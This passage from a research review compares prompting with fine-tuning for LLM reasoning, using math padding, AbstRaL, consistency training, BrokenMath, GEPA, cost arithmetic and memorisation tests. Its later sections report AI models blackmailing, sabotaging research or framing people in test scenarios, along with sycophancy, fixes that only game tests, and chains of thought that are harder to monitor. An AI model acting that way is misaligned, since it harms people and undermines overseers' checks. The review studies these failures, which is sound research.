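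For the second remedy, Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, a small open reasoning model, on a tenth of the examples from its earlier supervised training. They left about a quarter of these unchanged and put up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation before the rest. The answers kept their full-length reasoning, so the model practised reasoning at length despite the padding. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

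| Text before the problem | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% (2,671) | 96.1% (2,869) |
| Conversation, 16,000 tokens | 92.2% (1,781) | 94.5% (2,674) |
| Conversation, 32,000 tokens | 89.1% (1,611) | 89.8% (2,606) |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4% (1,908) | 93.8% (2,806) |

After fine-tuning, the model wrote nearly as much on padded problems as on clean ones, but it regained little of the lost accuracy. When the padding was Shakespeare, the accuracy gap between padded and clean problems shrank from 3.1 to 2.3 points, a change of four problems. The gap also shrank slightly with the shorter conversations, but with the longer ones it grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points. The extra writing was less useful than it would have been on clean problems.

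The 32,000-token tests were longer than any training example, since those stopped at 16,000 tokens, but they used the same kinds of padding. Accuracy rose in every row, including on clean problems, so some of the improvement may come from further training in general. A control model trained on the same examples without padding would have shown how much.

These results cannot show which remedy works better, because the prompt was tested on olympiad problems with three fairly large models, while fine-tuning was tested on easier problems with a small one. Fine-tuning also took much more effort, about a day on eight high-end processors.

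A further experiment suggests a simpler remedy. The researchers took reasoning that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, and let it continue. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays left in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on clean problems. Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, well below its 74.5% on clean problems.

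Removing irrelevant text is a form of prompting, and here it worked better than asking for more effort. But it requires knowing which text is irrelevant, and that is harder in a long working session than when the irrelevant text is a Shakespeare play. Mathematical lemmas and proofs that were not chosen to fit the problem shortened the reasoning about as much as the plays did.

### Training a model to work with symbols

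Small changes to school mathematics problems, such as new names and numbers, lower many models' scores. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training models to find the general form of a problem before calculating anything. Suppose that Li is 12, Jung is two years older, and the question is how old Jung is. The method replaces the numbers with the symbols in0 and in1. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes a formula, out0 = in0 + in1. A separate program then puts the numbers back and calculates the answer. The model can't use a memorised answer of 14, because it isn't given the numbers.

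Training began with SFT on solutions rewritten in this form and continued with GRPO. One reward was for a correct final answer. The other measured how close the model's formula was to the reference formula:

reward = r_max × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer formula)

The edit distance is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one formula into the other. If the model writes out0 = in0 − in1, one of five symbols is wrong, so the model gets 80% of the maximum. Checking only the final answer would give it no credit for this nearly correct formula.

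The main prompting baseline put eight worked examples before each problem. The table also includes ordinary RL on the same school problems, and the new method without its RL stage. The first two columns use 100 problems, and the scores on altered problems are averaged over 50 new versions of each. The last two columns use 1,319 problems, with and without an added condition that is on topic but doesn't help solve the problem.

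| Model and method | Original (100) | New names and numbers | Original (1,319) | Distracting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, eight examples | 38.0% | 34.0% | 42.4% | 22.7% |
| Same model, ordinary RL | 35.0% | 32.3% | 38.0% | 15.2% |
| Same model, AbstRaL without RL | 36.0% | 29.6% | 35.7% | 28.3% |
| Same model, AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| 7 billion weights, eight examples | 95.0% | 87.7% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
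| Same model, ordinary RL | 96.0% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Same model, AbstRaL without RL | 82.0% | 78.5% | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Same model, AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 82.3% |

For the smaller model, AbstRaL is clearly better than the prompt on every test. The benefit is less clear for the larger model, which specialises in mathematics. Changing the names and numbers lowered its score by 7.3 points with the prompt and by 0.8 with AbstRaL, but 4 points of that 6.5-point improvement came from a lower score on the original problems. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training may have reduced the model's reliance on problems it had seen before. This is consistent with the results, since relying less on recall would lower scores only on familiar problems. The method could also have made some problems harder to solve, and a difference of four problems out of 100 is too small to show which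 explanation is right.

The type of training mattered at least as much as the choice between training and prompting. Ordinary RL did about as well as the prompt on problems with new names and numbers, but AbstRaL without RL did worse at both model sizes. Gao and colleagues think this is because SFT teaches the model the particular stories in its examples along with the general method.

The comparison with prompting was uneven in two ways. AbstRaL used thousands of training problems, while the prompt held eight examples. AbstRaL also replaced the numbers in each problem with symbols, while the main baseline kept the ordinary text. When the trained model did all the steps itself, without outside help, its accuracy on the altered problems fell by at most a point, so that help was not decisive. Another prompt had the model write a short program for each problem, which also leaves the arithmetic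 to a computer, and it did slightly worse than ordinary worked examples. Gao and colleagues did not prompt a model without this training to follow the full symbolic procedure, citing earlier work in which models were poor at learning it from examples in a prompt.

The altered problems are similar to the training problems, so they test the models only slightly out of distribution. Gao and colleagues also tested the trained models on other subjects without worked examples. The larger model's score on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, but most of its other gains were below one point. The baselines in these tests were other training methods, so the results don't show how well a good prompt would have done.

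### Suggested answers and consistency training

Models also tend to agree with an answer that the user suggests, which is called *sycophancy*. They often then write reasoning that supports the answer without mentioning that the user suggested it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used training to reduce this tendency in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now outdated.

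*Consistency training* uses pairs of prompts that ask the same thing. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an example in which one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The other says that the user thinks it is 14 and asks whether that is right. The model first answers the neutral prompt, and SFT then teaches it to give the same response to the prompt with the suggestion. In symbols, training lowers

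L(θ) = −E[ log p(y | x, cue; θ) ]

where x is the question and y is a response that the original model gave to x alone. The developer needs no correct answers, only a way to add and remove the cue. The idea is similar to training a model on inferences it has drawn from its prompt, because both methods store in the weights what the model could already do with better text in front of it.

Chua and colleagues measured the habit by how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when it was suggested. Before training, the model chose that answer on 35.5% of questions with the suggestion and 12.5% without it, a difference of 23 points. Consistency training reduced the difference to 3 points. A control model, trained for as long on its own answers to neutral prompts, still had a difference of 16 points. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, so the improvement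 was not limited to familiar material.

The training also partly protected the model from eight kinds of cue it had not practised on, such as a mislabelled example or the follow-up question "Are you sure?" Their average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. The effect of a mislabelled example fell from 36 to 10 points, but the effect of a written argument for the wrong answer fell only from 67 to 59. The model remained as sensitive as before to changes in a question's wording.

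Chua and colleagues' control was another training run, so the study does not directly compare training with prompting. However, some of its test prompts contain a warning. The prompt with the mislabelled example told the model to ignore incorrect labels, but the example still swayed the untrained model by 36 points. The warning alone was therefore far from sufficient, though we can't tell how much it helped because the study did not test the same prompt without it.

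Asking a neutral question is a form of prompting, and the model's accuracy on neutral questions is a rough upper limit for what the training can achieve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 61.7% of questions correctly without a suggestion and 48.0% with a wrong one. After training, it answered 59.0% correctly with the wrong suggestion. Users who leave their own opinion out of the question get the full benefit without any training, but a developer cannot rely on them to do that.

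In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off. The method made all of them less sycophantic without lowering their scores on neutral questions. Training on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for the earlier study generally worked less well than training on each model's own answers. Hou and colleagues had also found that the source of the example answers mattered in mathematics.

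Irpan and colleagues also overwrote a small Gemma model's internal representations while it read a question with a suggested wrong answer, replacing them with those from the neutral version of the question. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training the same model to produce matching representations by itself raised the figure only to 64%. As with the Shakespeare text, removing the influence of the extra words worked better than training the model to resist it.

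Consistency training suits only cues that should make no difference to the answer. If a developer paired a classic puzzle with an altered version of it, the training would teach the model to give the classic answer to both. The training can also make a model ignore too much. On tasks that required repeating a user's mistake exactly, the score of Chua and colleagues' model fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Because the model learns to copy whatever it does on the neutral prompt, the method can spread bad behaviour as well as good. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

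### False theorems

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly in *BrokenMath*, by trying both on the same model and the same test. They changed 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false statements and asked models to prove them. For example, they changed a theorem that a certain kind of polynomial has at least one non-real root into the claim that all its roots are real. A model fails if it writes a "proof" without identifying the error. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, failed on 28.5% of the statements.

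The main comparison used Qwen3-4B. The first prompt told the model to check whether the statement was correct before trying to prove it. A second approach had it repeatedly check and revise its own proof, and a third added warnings about false statements to that process. For fine-tuning, the researchers altered about half of a separate set of 15,000 problems and collected Qwen3-4B's own answers. They kept the answers that identified a false statement and recovered the true one, along with attempts at unaltered problems. This gave 13,000 examples, from which they drew a training set of mostly false statements.

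| Remedy for Qwen3-4B | False statements "proved" |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.9% |
| Prompt to check the statement | 43.7% |
| Repeated self-checking | 43.1% |
| Repeated self-checking with warnings | 32.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the prompt's advantage over fine-tuning is probably real, but it is less certain that fine-tuning helped at all. The prompt worked even better on DeepSeek-V3.1, where it cut the failure rate by 34.4 points from 70.1%. General instructions to be careful had a much smaller effect on altered puzzles. One likely reason for the difference is that this prompt named the exact step the models were leaving out.

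When Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the true opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model follows the user's framing instead of its own judgement. The result is good evidence that the framing matters, but an attempted proof does not show that the model could identify which statement was true.

The test used new problems altered by the same procedure as the training problems, which should have favoured fine-tuning. Its small effect may be partly due to the training data, which contained only Qwen3-4B's own successes and therefore no examples of catching the errors it always missed. Training on answers from a stronger model, or RL with a reward for spotting false statements, might have helped more.

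Repeated self-checking uses extra computation on every question, whereas a fine-tuned model needs none when answering. Fine-tuning also raised the share of original, true problems solved from 33.6% to 37.9%. A prompt that encourages suspicion could make a model reject true theorems, so a complete comparison would need to test prompts on true problems too. It would also need to test the fine-tuned model with the prompt, since the benefits of the two could add up.

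### Rewriting prompts automatically

Trials that use hand-written prompts may underestimate what prompting can do, because a person tries only a few wordings while training adjusts the weights over many steps. *Automatic prompt optimisation* reduces this imbalance by using a program to write and test many prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared one such method with GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B.

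GEPA starts from a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current prompt on three training problems and records the model's working, the scores and written feedback on what went wrong.
2. A language model reads these records and writes a revised prompt.
3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three problems and keeps it only if the average score improves.
4. It tests each prompt it keeps on a separate validation set, then chooses which prompt to revise next.

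Step 4 chooses at random among the prompts that do best on at least one validation problem, so a prompt that solves a few unusual problems can still be chosen even if its average is mediocre. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average.

| Task | No optimisation | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
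|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several articles (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Hiding private details in requests (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Following rules about form (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Varied mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

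GEPA did better on five of the six tasks and used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues also give a figure of up to 35 times fewer, but this counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt, not the 3,593 it used in total.

GEPA's biggest leads were on the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia, and one of its prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini suggests why. It instructs the model to use the second search to look for what the first one missed instead of repeating the original question. If the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A prompt can state this rule directly, while with GRPO the model has to learn it from scores. The prompt supplies a method the model was not using, which is different from telling it to think harder.

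On competition mathematics, the task closest to pure reasoning, however, GRPO raised the score by almost 11 points and GEPA by less than 5. The test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so GRPO's lead amounts to nine of 150 answers. On the other mathematics test, the two methods differed by about one problem. These results give no clear reason to prefer prompts, even automatically written ones, for mathematical reasoning.

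Most of the test questions were new examples of the same kind as the training questions. The exception was IFBench, whose test used 58 rules about form that were absent from the training data. GEPA gained only about five correct answers out of 294 there, and GRPO lost about three. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts fell to 28.2, well below the starting score, so prompts can evidently overfit too.

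GEPA used fewer rollouts than GRPO but got more information from each one. On the search tasks, for instance, GEPA's written feedback named the articles the model had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. It is reasonable to count this as an advantage of GEPA, since weight updates cannot use a written explanation directly. But it also means that the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the prompt instead of the weights. Supervised training on corrected answers could have used some of the same information.

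GRPO may also have performed worse than it could have. After 24,000 rollouts it had improved by one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The team tried several settings by hand and mostly used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because full fine-tuning on a simpler version of HoVer left a similar one.

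Prompts optimised for one model can also improve another. Those written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0, and prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. Weight changes made to Qwen3 8B cannot be transferred to a commercial model this way.

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for irrelevant additions to the prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025. Mixing a few trivia sentences about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the format instructions cut the score from 76% to 10%. In most of the failures, the model copied the placeholder from the instructions where its final result should have been, so it had misread the format but may still have been able to solve the problems.

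## Costs, side effects and developers' reports on their own models

Most of the trials compared only accuracy. When two remedies work about equally well, the choice may depend on their cost or on whether they damage skills that the trial didn't test.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a developer adds 2,000 tokens of instructions and worked examples to every query, but could instead train a model to do the task without them. If training costs F once and saves s per query, the developer recovers the training cost after F/s queries.

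OpenAI's current price list, *Flagship models*, lists only GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for fine-tuning, so an OpenAI customer has to choose between prompting a current model and training an older one. GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced current model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 and $12 for the same amounts, plus $25 per million training tokens.

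The other quantities are assumptions. The training set has 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, so three passes through it use 3 million tokens, which cost $75. Writing and checking each example costs $5. F is therefore $5,075, nearly all of it for data. Each query has 500 tokens of its own and gets a 300-token answer.

cost with the prompt = (2,500 × $2 + 300 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0080

cost after training = (500 × $3 + 300 × $12) / 1,000,000 = $0.0051

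Training saves $0.0029 per query and recovers its cost after 1.75 million queries. If the examples are free, for instance because a program can generate them, that takes about 26,000 queries.

*Prompt caching* changes this result. The provider stores its processing of text that many prompts start with and charges less to reuse it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the cached price is $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price. The 2,000 added tokens then cost $0.0002 instead of $0.0040, and the whole query costs $0.0042. This is less than a query to the trained model costs, so training never pays for itself.

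Storing the text in a 30-minute cache costs 1.25 times the input price, so caching saves money from the second query within that time. It helps only if the added text stays the same. If a system looks up different worked examples for each question, the input would cost close to the full price.

Sampling several answers to each question, as self-consistency does, multiplies the cost. The figures in the table are based on a separate request for each answer, with caching only for the 2,000 added tokens.

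| Answers per question | Caching | Prompted GPT-6.1 Sol | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | Training pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | No | $0.0080 | $0.0051 | 1.75 million questions |
| One each | Yes | $0.0042 | $0.0051 | Never |
| Five prompted, one trained | No | $0.0400 | $0.0051 | About 145,000 |
| Five prompted, one trained | Yes | $0.0210 | $0.0051 | About 319,000 |
| Five each | No | $0.0400 | $0.0255 | 350,000 |
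| Five each | Yes | $0.0210 | $0.0255 | Never |

Training looks best on cost when one answer from the trained model is as good as a vote over five from the prompted one. Caching helps less in that case because it doesn't lower the price of output, which is also why a long chain of thought can add more to the cost than a long prompt. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning from GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.01, two and a half times as much as the 2,000 added input tokens cost without caching.

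This calculation compares two different models and doesn't account for which one answers better. If a developer could fine-tune GPT-6.1 Sol and still pay the same price per token, the savings would cover the cost of training after about 1.3 million queries without caching, or about 25 million with caching.

Some businesses have that many queries. In an older announcement, OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the tokens in its prompts by 80%. Indeed went from sending fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million. At that volume, saving $0.0029 per message would recover $5,075 in under three days. This is a success story from the company selling the service, but the arithmetic is plausible for a large customer that doesn't use caching.

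### Access, examples and answer checks

A written prompt works on any model that accepts text, while training requires either the weights or a service run by whoever holds them. OpenAI is closing its service. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On July 2, OpenAI also barred those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can continue training for the coming months, and a further change is due on January 6, 2027. A new customer wanting to train a model therefore needs another provider or a model with downloadable weights.

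| Remedy | Access needed | Examples needed | Automatic check of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Any model that accepts text | None, or a few | Not needed |
| Soft prompt | Weights, which stay unchanged | A training set | Useful for filtering examples |
| SFT | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Hundreds to many thousands of example answers | Useful for filtering examples |
| RL | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Problems, without example answers | Essential |

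Automatic prompt optimisation also needs a way to score answers, although the person running it never touches the weights.

RL needs answers that can be checked automatically, so whether it is possible often depends on the last column. Checks are easy to write for mathematics and code, but a program can't easily tell whether a legal argument is sound. The generator of Knights and Knaves puzzles supplies both the altered versions and their answers, but for most practical questions someone has to write both by hand.

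### Lost skills

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In the navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, extra SFT nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow new direction words, while RL improved it. One likely reason is that RL strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas SFT often makes it copy answers it would rarely have written.

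The KL divergence between the model after training and the model before it makes the difference concrete:

KL = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of attempts. The smallest change that would make it always right is to drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their existing proportions. Each correct answer then becomes 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as likely, and the KL divergence from the original model is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Now suppose SFT instead teaches the model to always give one expert solution, which the original model would write once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence is then log 1,000, or about 6.9. Both versions always solve the problem, but the second differs much more from the original model.

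This doesn't prove that the second version forgets more, because the change might affect only problems of this kind. It does fit a concern in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, which attributes some loss of existing abilities to the mismatch between expert answers and what the model would write itself. The survey describes several ways to reduce the damage:

- One group of methods adds a KL penalty to SFT, like the one in the RL objective.
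- Another method has a stronger model correct the wrong steps in the trained model's own answers, with as few edits as possible.
- A third gives more weight to examples that the model already finds easy, so that training changes it less.

The third method gives hard examples less weight, which is a drawback because they are usually the ones a model can learn from. The survey also lists a method that gives them more weight, so that the model learns new knowledge.

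RL can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In practice it tends to favour common correct answers, although the calculation assumes that it keeps all correct answers in proportion. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models solved fewer problems than the original models when both had hundreds of attempts. A user who takes the first answer may never notice this loss.

### Private data in the weights

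Training can also store private information from the examples. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with *membership inference attacks*, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, since a model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it has not seen. The score is again an AUC, here the chance that the attack rates a training text as more likely to be training data than an unseen text. Guessing scores 0.5.

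The study fine-tuned Llama 2-7B in two separate ways, by training only its output layer and by using LoRA, which adds weights. It also tried three methods that train vectors and leave the model's weights unchanged: the soft prompt of Lester and colleagues; *prefix tuning*, which adds vectors at every layer; and *P-tuning*, which uses a small extra network to produce the vectors. The table gives the scores for the simplest attack after five passes through the data.

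| Training data | Output layer | LoRA | Prefix tuning | Soft prompt | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written from facts | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| News summaries | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The attack on the trained vectors did little or no better than guessing. A failure to learn doesn't fully explain this, because the soft prompt predicted new text better than either weight-based method on the Wikipedia articles and news summaries, although it did slightly worse on the sentences written from facts. Prefix tuning leaked little but predicted new text worst on all three datasets.

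Hou, Wu and colleagues suggest that the vectors shift the model's attention without changing how it relates the words of a text to one another. A simpler explanation may be limited storage. Their soft prompt took the place of eight tokens, or about 33,000 numbers in this model, which is far too few to hold thousands of passages.

Model size also mattered for the weight-based methods. When the researchers trained all the weights on the Wikipedia articles, the attack was almost perfect on Llama models with one and seven billion weights. With LoRA, the attack did no better than guessing on any model of up to 1.5 billion weights, but scored 0.79 on the seven-billion-weight model. A test on a small model therefore doesn't show that LoRA is safe on a larger one.

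The scores of the weight-based methods also rose as training went on. This makes it risky to repeat a few hundred examples many times if they contain personal data, although such repetition helped with long reasoning in experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues.

Detecting that someone's medical record was in the training data reveals something private, but it doesn't let an attacker read the record. The tests used small, fairly old models, and the low scores apply to trained vectors, not written prompts. If a written prompt includes real records, they are there in plain text and the model may repeat them in an answer. The developer can delete them from the prompt immediately, though, while removing a record from the weights usually means retraining the model.

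### Side effects of prompts

A prompt has no lasting effect on a model, so a developer can easily withdraw a harmful one but has to include a useful one in every application. A prompt's effect can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic on its own models, describes a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged the research much less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used other, randomly chosen names. Earlier training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the name, so some of a model's sensitivity to the wording of a prompt may come from its training.

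Irrelevant text in a long prompt can also make a model's answers worse, as happened when Shakespeare's plays were placed before mathematics problems. Even relevant text is expensive in large amounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, prompts of more than 272,000 tokens cost twice the usual input price. Putting a 300,000-token collection of facts before each question would cost $6.00 per question, or $0.60 if the collection were cached. Lampinen and colleagues found that models combined facts better when the facts were in the prompt than when they were stored in the weights, but sending such a long prompt with every question would be too expensive for most applications.

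A prompt written for one model will run on its replacement but may not work as well, and OpenAI advises developers to try representative requests on both models before switching. A fine-tuned model on OpenAI's service stops working when the company retires its base model. The developer keeps the training examples but has to pay to fine-tune a new model, if a suitable service still exists.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

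The companies that build the largest models can run training experiments that outsiders cannot, but they decide which results to publish. Their reports are therefore good evidence that a method can work, but only weak evidence of how often it does. A comparison between two training sets on the same model and test is more informative than a low failure rate for a finished product. Negative results deserve extra weight because a company usually has little to gain from publishing them.

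Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets mainly by testing the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They were aiming for good conduct rather than correct reasoning about puzzles, but the difficulty is similar. A model can learn to refuse in scenes that resemble the test without learning why refusing is right, much as it can learn the answer to one version of a puzzle without learning how to solve it.

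The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the AI always resisted temptation. They then produced better examples by adding instructions to the prompt, such as asking the model to think carefully about an AI's role and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to give such answers without them. In a third training set, users rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemmas, and the AI gave thoughtful answers when they asked for advice.

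| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar cases, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of cases like the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. This is dangerous for a developer, because the test no longer reveals the remaining misbehaviour.

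In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, training on advice left the rate of misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting may have improved several things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, but it does show that examples of acceptable conduct can teach very little if the answers are poor.

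Released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those cases. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between training sets.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in another the benefits lasted through later RL. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled it better also did better on open questions and on the blackmail test, which is some evidence against this worry. But the models still answered differently when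 asked what Claude thinks and what they think, so the documents had not fully changed how they described their own views.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for a similar method. Midtraining is a stage between initial training and later fine-tuning. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misbehaving AIs, which made it behave worse in settings close to those in the documents. Most of this effect disappeared after the model learned to reason, and it didn't carry over to more realistic conversations and tasks. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs led to scores similar to those from training on documents about misbehaving ones. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain their different results. OpenAI calls its results early, but they are a good reason not to assume that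 Anthropic's apply generally.

Documents may mainly affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained some models on documents discussing a *model spec*, a written account of how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. Several principles can fit the same examples, just as both addition and a shortcut can give the right answer for 7 and 6, and the documents seem to influence which principle the model adopts.

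Training against a test can produce a fix that works beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several public tests while preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not trained against, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests may have meant that narrow fixes raised scores less. Since these were the best methods from an automated search, a developer's first attempt would probably do worse.

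Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments from May, which found that some training sets carried over much better than others. It suggests that sets that carry over well are still hard to find in practice, even for a company that knows the method.

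Checking for narrow changes may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, its written steps are weaker evidence of whether training has changed how it reasons or only what it answers. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal representations directly.
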